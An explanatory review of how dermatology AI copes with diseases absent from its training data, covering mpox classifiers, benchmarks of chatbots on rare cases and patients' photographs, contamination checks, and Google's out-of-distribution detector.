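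Another test of the features is more convincing because it needs no classifier. For each image, the team found the ten images with the most similar features, counted the share with the same label, and subtracted the share expected by chance. The cancer network scored 0.42 on moles and cancers but 0.06 on SCIN, where DermLIP scored 0.23 and even DINOv3 scored 0.16. The cancer network's features hardly distinguished the new conditions, so it lacked more than their names. Kunwor and colleagues suggest that training on moles and melanomas discards details that are useless for that task but essential for telling eczema from ringworm.

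### What ten examples can teach

With DermLIP's features, a probe trained on ten labelled examples from each of the seven categories (70 images) scored 0.41, while one trained on 70% of the patients (about 4,500 images) scored 0.36. Far more data would normally improve a classifier, but the team used the same probe settings for every model without tuning, so the larger probe may have been poorly fitted. If so, the finding that ten examples per category recover most of the attainable performance is partly due to an underestimate of what is attainable.

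Guessing would score 0.14, so 0.41 is a gain from very little work. Averaged over the seven groups, though, the model still puts well over half the images in the wrong one. Even a right answer is of limited use to a doctor, because a group such as "infectious" covers fungal, viral and bacterial diseases that need different medicines. Ten examples from that group could also be of ten different diseases, so the experiment doesn't show that ten photographs would teach a model to recognise one missing disease.

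A model's pretrained features limit how much a few examples can help. The cancer network gained nothing from ten examples per category, so a developer starting from it would have to continue its pretraining on images of the missing conditions. Finding those images is harder than getting the computing power, which is less of an obstacle than it was. Sağlam and colleagues ran ADAPT's pretraining on a single graphics processor in a third of the time that DINOv3's method took.

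### The right group under the wrong name

In the Lyon test, PanDerm was better at telling cancers from harmless lesions than at naming the type of lesion. Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran (2026), in *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology*, looked for the same pattern in 12,345 dermoscopic images from Türkiye, covering 40 kinds of lesion. They trained small classifiers on each foundation model's features to choose among the 40 kinds, then added up the predicted probabilities within each broader group.

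MedSigLIP, a general medical model, had a weighted F1 of 0.70 on the 40 kinds, 0.92 on four broad groups and 0.96 on telling benign from malignant. The smaller version of PanDerm scored 0.64, 0.89 and 0.96. The figures for an intermediate level of 15 classes are suspect because most models scored lower there than on the 40 kinds, and merging classes should make the task easier.

The high scores for broad groups partly reflect the many common moles in the data, and they don't reflect some important errors. MedImageInsights, which scored highest on benign versus malignant, classified 28% of dysplastic compound moles as ordinary compound moles. Dysplastic moles can indicate a higher risk of melanoma, but both kinds are benign, so this mistake doesn't lower the benign-versus-malignant score.

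All 40 lesion types were in the training data, so the benchmark tests whether models confuse similar conditions they were trained on. The 2019 ISIC contest provides better evidence about diseases missing from the training data. Its leading algorithms labelled nearly half the images of unfamiliar benign conditions as cancer. A broad answer can therefore be safer than a precise one for a subtype the model identifies poorly, but it can still be wrong for a disease absent from the training data.

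Results also depend on the type of classifier trained on the existing features. On MedSigLIP's features, a small neural network reached 0.70 on the 40 kinds, but a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, reached only 0.47, so a poor result after adding a few examples doesn't prove that the features are inadequate.

### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is an example of a disease that suddenly became common when almost no image model had been trained on it. The virus causes fever and a rash that turns into pus-filled spots. Doctors identified the first human case in 1970, and the disease had been endemic in west and central Africa for decades, but image collections lacked it because of where people had gathered the pictures. By 5 August 2022, there were more than 28,700 confirmed cases in 93 countries.

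Mpox classifiers appeared within weeks. *Image Data collection and implementation of deep learning-based model in detecting Monkeypox* (Ahsan and Farjana, 7 June 2022) reported accuracies of 97% and 88% in two experiments. For *Monkeypox Skin Lesion Detection Using Deep Learning Models* (July 2022), Ali, Ahmed and colleagues gathered 102 mpox images of 55 patients from news sites, other websites and case reports, along with 126 images of chickenpox and measles. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The best was 83% accurate, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points between test runs, and the team put it online as a prototype screening tool.

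Some early mpox image collections were very poor. Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023), in *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images*, found that a collection presented as the first public one consisted of medically irrelevant pictures from Google and photography sites. Their experiments showed that a classifier could score well on it without relying on signs of the disease. *A Transfer Learning and Explainable Solution to Detect mpox from Smartphones images* (2023) reports that another collection included pictures of monkeys and hospital buildings.

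In the largest effort, *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection*, Thieme, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 518 mpox images and 12,045 images of other skin conditions. They tested it on 158 mpox images, all from laboratory-confirmed cases, and 126,477 other images. Sensitivity was 0.91 and specificity was 0.898. On 63 images from 12 new patients at Stanford, all men, sensitivity was 0.89.

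A specificity of 0.898 means many false alarms in public use. Suppose 1 in 100 people who photograph a rash has mpox. Among 10,000 users, the network would detect 91 of the 100 cases and raise a false alarm for about 1,010 of the other 9,900 people, so about one in twelve alarms would be correct. The errors were concentrated in diseases that look like mpox. The network classified 43% of images of orf, a viral infection that people catch from sheep and goats, as mpox, and 35% of chickenpox images. Thieme and colleagues built an app that combined the network with questions about symptoms and contacts, because a photograph alone was not enough to base advice on. The Berlin hospital Charité put the app online in June 2022, before the team began recruiting the Stanford patients in July.

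A sexual health clinic in Melbourne obtained good results by retraining only a model's last layer. In *Using AI to Differentiate Mpox From Common Skin Lesions*, Soe, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained on 274 mpox images and compared mpox with conditions the clinic sees, such as herpes, syphilis and genital warts. Their best model identified 55 of 70 mpox images in uncropped photographs and 66 of 70 after they cropped each one to the lesion, without any new training data.

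Few studies made realistic comparisons. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses* (Soe, Kusnandar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 studies, of which 110 concerned mpox, with a mean reported accuracy of 93%. Only 8 of the 140 tested a model on external or newly collected images, and only 17 confirmed the diagnoses by laboratory test or a clinician's review. Most mpox studies compared mpox with just a few other diseases. Of the 1,155 images in the three most popular public mpox sets, 84 were duplicates, so a model trained on one set and tested on another would have been tested on some of its training images.

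A few hundred images were therefore enough to build a classifier that separates mpox from many other conditions, but not to show how well it works on the patients who would use it.

### Skin-R1 and the cost of specialising

Newer models that answer in text might avoid the need to collect so many images, because they have learned from far broader data. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) built *Skin-R1* from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text. They trained it on 2,020 worked diagnoses derived from a textbook's chapters on skin tumours, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on 26,507 examples, mostly of moles, skin cancers and their look-alikes.

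Skin-R1 averaged 72% accuracy across five datasets outside its training data, compared with 50% for the unmodified Qwen model. On one of them, a web-scraped mpox collection whose source also contains chickenpox, smallpox, cowpox and measles, Skin-R1 scored 65% and the unmodified model scored 71%. A version that had the reinforcement learning but not the textbook stage scored 76%.

Every score on the mpox set is a multiple of 1/154, which implies 154 questions, so the fall amounts to 9 answers and could be chance. But the pattern agrees with what Kunwor and colleagues found in their skin cancer network. Skin-R1 improved on four sets of moles and skin cancers, the same kind of material as its training data, and the gain did not carry over to a viral rash.

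The questions were multiple choice, so the correct diagnosis was always among the options. Mpox was also probably in the pretraining data, since Qwen2.5-VL dates from 2025, when many mpox photographs were already online. The test therefore measures whether a model can recognise mpox when it is listed as an option, three years after the outbreak, and not how a model from 2021 would have handled the first patients.

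### Someone has to notice the disease first

Every method in this section requires someone to identify what is missing first. Rikhye and colleagues could favour scarce conditions because dermatologists had already diagnosed the Stanford cases. Someone still has to be able to label the images, even if only ten are needed. In 2022, clinicians and laboratories identified the mpox outbreak, and the image collections followed. Only 101 of the 676 mpox images that Thieme and colleagues assembled were published before May 2022, although doctors had known of the human disease for 52 years.

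Adjusting a model's scores could even make matters worse. Suppose a clinic in June 2022 used a classifier that couldn't output mpox. It would have to diagnose mpox patients with other conditions, probably including chickenpox. If doctors accepted those diagnoses, the clinic's records would show a rise in chickenpox, and recalibrating the model to match the records would make it more likely to misdiagnose the next mpox patient with chickenpox.

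Rikhye and colleagues acknowledge that labelled data are hard to obtain when the mix of diseases changes quickly, and that unexpected changes may require human intervention. Google's researchers have built a detector that flags unfamiliar cases, which could bring in a person sooner. Without one, people can discover a missing condition only if they notice the model's mistakes. Mpox had a laboratory test, thousands of patients and worldwide publicity. A rare tumour has none of these, and if a model classifies it as a harmless cyst, it may never reach the pathologist whose report would have supplied the first labelled example.

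## General-purpose AI models on rare diseases and patients' own photographs

Patients and doctors can photograph a rash and ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for an opinion, without using a dermatology model. These chatbots run on models trained on text and images about almost every subject, and they reply in ordinary sentences.

A chatbot has no fixed label set, so it can name any disease whose name it learned in training. But the companies behind these models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot list the skin conditions missing from it. The models have probably learned from text about most named diseases, but their training data may have included few or no photographs of many of them. Testing is therefore the only way to find out what the models can recognise.

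### DermCase, a benchmark built from case reports

Case reports, short articles in which doctors describe one or a few unusual patients, are the obvious source of test cases for rare diseases. Liu, Yang and colleagues used them to build a benchmark called DermCase, described in *Mind the Rarities* (March 2026). They collected 90,849 reports from 45 dermatology journals, kept those whose licences allow reuse, and dropped articles that described more than four cases. This left 6,354 cases with 26,030 images.

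The language model DeepSeek-R1 then extracted the facts of each case and wrote a question and a reference answer with five steps of reasoning. The question gives the patient's age, history and test results but doesn't describe the skin, so the model being tested has to work out its appearance from the images. More than a third of the images show tissue under a microscope, so a model often has more information than a doctor would at a first appointment.

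A dermatologist checked 50 cases and found the extracted facts accurate in 47, the question medically sound in 43 and the reasoning sound in 45. If the sample is representative, the whole set contains nearly 900 medically unsound questions.

DermCase covers 2,101 conditions, slightly more than the usual estimate for all of dermatology, presumably because the names come from free text and some diseases appear under more than one. Of these conditions, 1,277 have a single case. The most frequent diagnoses are basal cell carcinoma (86 cases), squamous cell carcinoma (83) and psoriasis (78), which are all common. Journals seldom publish ordinary examples of common diseases, so these patients were probably unusual in some other way. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models on case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, similarly notes that such records favour difficult cases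 and don't show how a model performs in routine practice.

### Scores and reasoning errors

Liu and colleagues tested 22 models that accept both images and text. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they have 2 to 27 billion parameters. The study did not include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to check whether each final diagnosis meant the same as the published one and to score the reasoning out of 100. The table shows six of the models.

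| Model | Training | Correct diagnosis | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | Medical | 26.1% | 56.1 |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 19.1% | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | General | 15.4% | 44.4 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | General | 14.5% | 36.4 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | Medical | 13.0% | 37.6 |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical | 11.0% | 19.3 |

The score for LLaVA-1.6, a general model, is unreliable because it is 20.6% in one of the paper's tables and 3.5% in another. The lower figure is more plausible because LLaVA-1.6 also had the lowest reasoning score of all 22 models.

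Liu and colleagues contrast the smaller MedGemma's 13.0% with the 71.8% that its developers reported on common skin conditions. Rarity explains only part of that gap, because the earlier test had 79 possible answers, whereas DermCase requires the model to name the condition without a list. DermFM-Zero's results showed how much a short list helps.

The models did better at listing possible diagnoses than at choosing one. To score these lists, the team converted each disease name to numbers with DermLIP's text network and rescaled the similarity r between two names:

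s = (r − 0.6) / 0.4

Two names count as a match if s is at least 0.83. If the reference lists four possible diagnoses and a model lists six, three of which match, the model's recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/6. The larger MedGemma had an average recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.37, so its lists included most of the reference diagnoses along with many others.

This similarity measure is crude. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with dermatologists' ratings of the same pairs, and the word "none" reached a similarity of 0.84 with at least one real disease. The measure is probably weakest for the rarest diseases, whose names seldom or never appeared in DermLIP's training data.

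For the error analysis, the team took 50 wrong answers from each model and had DeepSeek-R1 compare the reasoning with the reference. It marked 5,634 errors, about five per answer:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading the image | 26.9% |
| Contradictory logic | 18.5% |
| False medical facts | 18.3% |
| Missing steps | 17.2% |
| Wrong account of how the disease arises | 13.1% |
| Other | 6.0% |

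Nearly a third of the errors were false facts or wrong disease mechanisms, as one would expect from a model that has learned little about a disease. But the error percentages combine common and rare diagnoses, and they count the weakest models as heavily as the strongest. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the reference reasoning, so it may have marked down sound arguments that differed from its own.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 5,154 cases and tested them on 771 others. Accuracy rose by 53% relative to its starting value for the larger MedGemma and by 152% for the smaller one. If those starting values match the table, accuracy went from 26% to about 40% for the larger model and from 13% to about 33% for the smaller one.

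Part of this gain could come from diagnoses that appear in both the fine-tuning and test sets. Some articles describe several patients with the same rare disease, and unless the team kept each article's cases together, one patient could be in the fine-tuning set and another in the test set. But one case in five has a diagnosis that no other case shares, so if the 771 test cases were drawn at random, about 155 of them were of conditions with no example in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on those cases would directly measure how well the models handle conditions missing from that data.

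### When the test cases are already in the training data

Liu and colleagues argue that rare cases make a better test than common ones, partly because models may already have been trained on datasets of common diseases. But they may have been trained on case reports too. The team kept only articles that anyone may reuse, which are also the easiest for AI developers to collect, and Derm1M already includes images from medical papers. For a very rare disease, only a handful of reports may exist, so a model could easily be tested on an article it was trained on.

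A model trained on a published report could give the right diagnosis without using the photograph. For example, if a report describes an aquarium owner with a line of lumps up one arm, a model might link those details to the published diagnosis, a bacterial infection caught from fish tanks, even if it could not reproduce a sentence of the article.

Models also memorise text word for word. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 10,000 hospital records from Yale. The models became better at diagnosis, but they reproduced between 2% and 30% of the text, measured in runs of 30 tokens (words or parts of words), including 3,192 pieces of protected patient information.

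Contamination of this kind raises scores, so it cannot explain why the best model in DermCase reached only 26%. It matters more when a commercial model scores well. Researchers have tried several checks for it, mostly outside dermatology.

One way to check whether a model saw a text in training is to ask the model to complete it. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the exact second sentence. A manual review of the 10% of answers closest to the originals found no exact matches, although the reports were published before the models' training cutoffs. *EarlyDx* (2026) ran a stricter version with hospital radiology reports. It compared each continuation with both the true text and a randomly chosen report, because radiologists' stock phrases make some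 overlap inevitable. The test could not rule out earlier exposure for the commercial models. No test from the outside can exclude the possibility that training on a text changed a model's answers without enabling it to recite the text, as *EarlyDx* points out.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) divides published cases into those that appeared before and after each model's stated knowledge cutoff, then compares how often the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one. A much higher rate on the older cases would suggest that the model had learned the answers in training. The study had to exclude models whose developers don't state a cutoff. The method also needs enough new cases, which are hard to find for a disease that doctors report once every few years.

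Keeping the test private is more dependable. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, makes 30% of its cases public and withholds the rest. The paper also shows what contamination would look like, using two systems built with access to the public answers. One received them in its prompt, and the other was a small MedGemma model fine-tuned on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A similar gap in a commercial model's scores would be a warning sign of contamination.

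A benchmark should also remove anything that identifies the source article. In part of its experiment, *AI Consilium* gave models each article's title and permanent identifier along with the case, which could have helped them recall the published diagnosis. Running an image benchmark without the pictures would show how much of the score comes from the patient's history and test results alone.

All of these controls address only whether a particular case was in the training data. A private photograph of Merkel cell carcinoma can test whether a model recognises the cancer in a new patient, but the model has almost certainly trained on text about the disease. To test a chatbot on a disease absent from its pretraining data, researchers would need one that nobody had described before the model's training cutoff, and very few such diseases exist.

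### Three models and patients' phone pictures

Case reports contain pictures that doctors chose for publication, whereas people who consult a chatbot send whatever photographs they take with their phones. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, September 2026) compared three inexpensive commercial models with dermatologists on pictures of this kind from SCIN, the collection that Kunwor and colleagues also used. Volunteers sent in the photographs, and up to three US dermatologists each suggested up to three diagnoses.

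SCIN's public files merge the dermatologists' suggested diagnoses into one list. Each dermatologist had listed diagnoses in order of falling confidence, so Dolphin and Knowles took any rise in confidence as the start of the next dermatologist's list. This worked for 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists had judged clear enough to assess, and those 78 were harder than the rest. Dolphin and Knowles then held out one dermatologist at a time and compared that dermatologist, and each model, with the other two, which gave three comparisons per case and 234 in total.

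In the table, the first figure for each model is from the photographs alone. The second is from a run that also included the patient's details, such as age, skin type, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted.

| Measure of agreement with the other two dermatologists | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion is on either doctor's list | 74.4% | 68.4%, 64.5% | 56.8%, 64.1% | 55.1%, 53.0% |
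| First suggestion is on either doctor's list | 58.1% | 55.1%, 50.6% | 43.2%, 50.0% | 34.2%, 39.3% |
| Any suggestion is on both doctors' lists | 30.8% | 30.8%, 27.3% | 24.8%, 26.1% | 19.2%, 20.5% |
| First suggestion is the doctors' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1%, 25.1% | 21.8%, 22.6% | 17.1%, 22.2% |

On the last measure, Gemini led the dermatologist by one comparison out of 234. Dolphin and Knowles fairly describe the two as essentially equal, but the dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' first choice less than a third of the time, and no biopsy confirmed the diagnoses. The scores therefore measure how closely a model's diagnoses resemble a dermatologist's, on pictures that dermatologists found hard to interpret.

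Adding the patient's details lowered Gemini's scores on all four measures, raised Claude's on all four, and raised GPT-4o-mini's on three while lowering the fourth. The paper's results don't support its statement that two of the three models got worse. Gemini's losses amount to 8 to 11 comparisons on each measure, so chance could account for some of them. PanDerm also did worse with extra information in the Lyon test, but the team had added photographs as well as patient data.

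Dolphin and Knowles matched each model's answers to SCIN's 370 categories and marked any answer that did not fit as wrong, so a model could not get credit for correctly diagnosing a rare disease outside the list. About a tenth of Claude's answers did not match, mostly because they were more specific than the categories, and this probably lowered its score on the strictest measure by about 5 points.

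The models also rated their confidence from one to five. When Gemini rated a diagnosis five, at least one dermatologist had also listed it 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The ratings for each model's first suggestion barely varied, averaging 4.1 to 4.2, and they had almost no correlation with the dermatologists' confidence in the same case (0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss most of the difficult ones. The test didn't look at unfamiliar diseases separately, but a rating that stays above four when dermatologists are unsure is unlikely to drop much for a disease missing from the training data.

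Dolphin and Knowles did not check whether the models had been trained on SCIN, a public dataset that includes diagnoses. They also left out the companies' most capable models because of the cost, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Confident errors on common lesions

In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) tested two of those stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in October 2026. He drew 200 lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses from MILK10k, ISIC's 2025 dataset. Half were harmless, but clinicians had been worried enough to remove them, so they were harder to diagnose than the moles most people have. For each lesion, the models received a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image, and had to choose one of six diagnoses or answer "unsure".

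For comparison, Lynch used Inception v3, an image network that Google published in 2015. He fine-tuned it for about twenty minutes on 68,011 images from the ISIC Archive, after removing the test lesions and all other images of the same patients.

| Biopsy result | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
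| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All correct | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The two chatbot models each overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra classified 75 lesions as basal cell carcinoma, three times the true number, which is how it found all 25 real cases. Claude classified 53 lesions as actinic keratosis when there were 20. At least 50 of GPT-6 Astra's 116 failures and at least 41 of Claude's 115 were specific wrong diagnoses, although the models could have answered "unsure". GPT-6 Astra assigned 95% confidence to basal cell carcinoma for an invasive melanoma with little pigment. Both models classified another melanoma, on a patient's ear, as a seborrhoeic keratosis that needed no follow-up.

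Inception scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't make it safer for melanoma, because it mistook more melanomas for harmless growths. Its first choice was a harmless growth for 14 of the 30 melanomas. GPT-6 Astra labelled 14 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, which would still prompt a biopsy, so it gave a harmless label to at most 8.

The test measures errors on familiar diseases and has little bearing on rare ones. All six diagnoses are common, and the chatbot models must have had many examples of each in training. Inception had the advantage of training on images from the same archive as the test. If the chatbot models had trained on MILK10k, which is public, their scores would be too high, if anything.

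Inception cannot name diseases outside the test, so its lead does not extend to them either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could name a Merkel cell carcinoma, for example, if the prompt allowed any diagnosis, but Lynch did not test whether they would.

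## Google's detector for conditions it was not trained on

The chatbots in Lynch's test could answer "unsure" but often gave a wrong diagnosis instead. Developers of medical image classifiers have mostly tried calculating a separate detection score for each image, which should be high when the patient's disease was absent from training. If the score passes a cut-off, the system abstains and a clinician takes the case.

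In 2021, Roy and colleagues at Google built a detector for the many uncommon skin diseases missing from a model's training data. They tested it on diseases absent from training, as the organisers of the 2019 ISIC contest had done. They also had more than a thousand real cases of other unfamiliar diseases to train on, which the contest's entrants did not have.

### Dividing the rare conditions three ways

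The team called a condition an inlier if the team's dataset held at least 100 cases of it. The classifier was meant to name these 26 conditions and abstain on the other 199, the outliers. Guha Roy and Ren (2022), two members of the team, point out in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* that developers can set this threshold where they like.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
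|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Inlier cases | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Outlier conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Outlier cases | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The training, validation and test sets all contain the same 26 inlier conditions, but they share no outlier conditions. The detector learns from 68 rare outlier conditions, the team chooses its settings on 66 others, and the published scores come from testing on the remaining 65.

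Dividing the cases at random would have made the test much easier, because the same outlier conditions would have appeared in both training and test. Each outlier condition in training has about 16 cases on average, so a network could have learned to recognise those conditions and scored well without being able to flag a disease absent from its training data.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how large this effect can be on ordinary photographs. They fitted detectors to images from outside the classifier's categories, then tested them on new images from the same source and on images from a source they had withheld. On ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, a score that needs no fitting had an AUROC of 0.891. A linear detector fitted to the network's features reached 0.989 on the familiar source and 0.917 on the withheld one, so about three quarters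 of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the fitted detector reached 0.945 on the familiar source and 0.747 on the withheld one, below the 0.808 of the unfitted score. The sizes of these drops don't carry over to Google's detector, because Google withheld diseases rather than whole datasets, but a detector could take the same shortcut with skin conditions.

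The mix of cases in Google's test is less realistic than the split. Outliers make up 22% of the whole dataset but 44% of the test cases. This changes the share of flagged patients who really have an unlisted condition, but not the AUROC.

### Scores from a classifier that has seen only the 26 conditions

The simplest detection score is the classifier's highest softmax probability, which can be misleadingly high, as in the earlier pink scar example. It had an AUROC of 0.721 on Google's test.

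Mahalanobis distance ignores the classifier's answer and uses its features instead. The developers calculate the average feature list μ_c for each condition c, and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary among patients with the same condition. The distance from an image with features f to condition c is:

d_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The detection score is the smallest of the 26 distances. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. A difference of 2 on a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance. A difference of 1 on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.25 adds 16, because patients with that condition vary little on that feature.

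Using this distance seems better than trusting the softmax share, but its AUROC was only 0.681. The near-OOD problem probably explains much of the failure. A photo of a rash the model was not trained on shares most of its features with a photo of eczema, including the redness, the surrounding skin and the lighting. The distance adds up differences across all features, so ordinary differences between patients can outweigh the few that distinguish the two diseases.

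### Learning from some rare diseases to detect others

Developers can use the 68 training outliers to teach the network how to respond to an unfamiliar disease. One method, outlier exposure, keeps the 26 answers but also trains the network to divide its probability evenly among them on outlier images, giving each answer 1/26, or 3.8%. The detection score is still the highest probability given to any answer. The developers hope that the network will also spread its probability across the answers for diseases missing from the training outliers.

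Another method adds a 27th "reject" class to the network and labels all 68 rare conditions with it. The detection score is the probability the network assigns to this class. Gessert and colleagues had used the same design in the ISIC contest with 353 improvised images. Google used images of real rare diseases and reached an AUROC of 0.756. The method's weakness is that the network has to learn a single class for conditions that look nothing alike, such as a blistering reaction and a benign growth.

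Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 conditions its own answer, for a total of 94, and changed the training loss. They called the method hierarchical outlier detection. The network first computes a softmax share for all 94 answers, and two sums follow from these:

p(in|x) = sum of the shares of the 26 inlier conditions

p(out|x) = sum of the shares of the 68 outlier conditions

The loss for each training image x has two terms:

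L = L_fine + λ · L_coarse

L_fine is −log of the probability the model assigns to the correct condition out of 94. L_coarse is −log p(in|x) if the patient has an inlier condition and −log p(out|x) if the condition is an outlier. The weight of L_coarse is λ.

Suppose two versions of the network receive the same training image of a rare disease. The shares below are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
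|---|---|---|
| Share for the correct rare disease | 5% | 5% |
| Share for the other 67 rare diseases | 45% | 5% |
| Share for the 26 common conditions | 50% | 90% |
| L_fine | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| L_coarse | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| L, with λ = 0.5 | 3.34 | 4.15 |

The fine term penalizes both versions equally, because both assign the correct disease a probability of 5%. But version A mostly confuses one rare disease with another, while version B's prediction would mislead the patient into thinking the rash is a common condition. The coarse term adds a larger penalty for B's mistake, so training pushes the network to identify the correct group even when it cannot identify the disease.

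In use, the detection score is p(out|x), the total probability assigned to the 68 rare conditions, however it is divided among them. A disease outside the 94 training conditions has no correct label, but it may slightly resemble several of the rare ones. If 35 of them get 2% each, none is a likely diagnosis, but p(out|x) is 70% and the system abstains.

Guha Roy and Ren report that the team also tried first sorting cases into inliers and outliers and then naming the conditions. This worked less well because the first step became a bottleneck that made the naming worse.

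### How much the new loss improved detection

| Detection score | Rare diseases in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 |
| Highest softmax share | No | 0.721 |
| One reject class | Yes | 0.756 |
| Hierarchical loss | Yes | 0.794 |

The new loss scored 0.073 higher than the softmax share. About half of that gain came from adding a reject class trained on rare diseases, and the other half from the change of loss. The last two rows are for networks that started from BiT-L, which Google had pretrained on a very large private collection of everyday photographs. The gain from the new loss was smaller with the other starting points that Guha Roy and Ren list:

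| Pretraining | Reject class | Hierarchical loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (labelled everyday photographs) | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.023 |
| BiT-L | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.038 |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.020 |
| MICLe (self-supervised, using several photographs of each patient) | 0.767 | 0.788 | 0.021 |

With 2,129 test cases, an AUROC near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.01. A gain of 0.02 is therefore small, but it appeared with all four starting points, so it is probably not due to chance. SimCLR and MICLe used the unlabelled skin images, but neither beat BiT-L once the team added the new loss, so pretraining on skin gave no clear advantage in detecting unfamiliar skin disease in this test.

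The team improved the results further with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. An ordinary deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starts. Google's "diverse" ensemble combined networks with different pretraining and different losses, some with a reject class and some with the hierarchical loss. It beat the ordinary ensemble both at detecting outliers and at naming the 26 inliers. Averaging helps because networks tend to agree on familiar diseases and make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones. If one network assigns an unfamiliar rash a 90% probability of eczema and another assigns it a 90% probability of psoriasis, the average for each disease is at most 50%. The drawback is that the clinic has to run several networks for every patient.

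### What the detector would do with 1,000 patients

For the hierarchical loss, Roy and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 65.9% at a true positive rate of 95%. The meaning of these rates depends on whether inliers or outliers count as positive, which they don't state. One of their other measures treats inliers as positive, but they also use the term "outlier recall", which treats outliers as positive.

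Suppose 1,000 patients use the system and 200 of them have an unlisted condition.

When listed conditions count as positive, the developer sets the cut-off so that the system answers for 95% of the 800 patients with a listed condition. The system also answers for 65.9% of the 200 patients with an unlisted condition. These 132 patients are the false positives, and all of them get a wrong diagnosis.

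If unlisted conditions count as positives, the system catches 95% of the 200 patients who have one and misses 10. The false positives are the patients with a listed condition whom it refers to a clinician, which is 65.9% of 800, or 527.

| | Listed conditions positive | Unlisted conditions positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted conditions caught | 68 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Unlisted conditions given a wrong name | 132 | 10 |
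| Listed conditions referred | 40 of 800 | 527 of 800 |
| All referrals | 108 | 717 |
| Referrals that do have an unlisted condition | 63% | 27% |

Papers in this field usually count known conditions as positive, so the first reading is more likely. The choice matters less in practice than it appears from the table, because a developer can move the cut-off. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.794 implies a false positive rate of about 69% under either reading, close to the published figure. The same detector could then roughly produce the results in either column, depending on the cut-off. A cut-off in the middle would catch about 144 of the 200 unlisted conditions and refer about 225 patients with listed ones.

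The detector is not a reliable safeguard at any setting. Even the middle cut-off misses 56 of the 200 unlisted conditions and refers more than a third of all patients. Moving the cut-off reduces one of these problems but worsens the other. Patients who are not referred can still get a wrong diagnosis, because the classifier also confuses the 26 conditions with one another.

### The cost matrix

Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many unneeded referrals are worth one avoided error. The team proposed a matrix of penalties for this:

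| | System names a listed condition | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a listed condition | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Patient has an unlisted condition | 1 | 0 |

Guha Roy and Ren give wrong answers the highest penalty because they can erode users' trust. They give an unneeded referral half that penalty, since the user at least knows to seek further advice.

These penalties imply a rule for each patient. Let q be the chance that the patient has an unlisted condition, and e the chance that the classifier gives the wrong name when the condition is listed. Naming a condition costs q + (1 − q)e on average, and abstaining costs 0.5(1 − q). Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

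q / (1 − q) > 0.5 − e

If the classifier is wrong on one in four listed conditions (a hypothetical figure), the system should abstain whenever q, the probability that the condition is unlisted, is above 20%. If the classifier is wrong on more than half of them, the system should always abstain.

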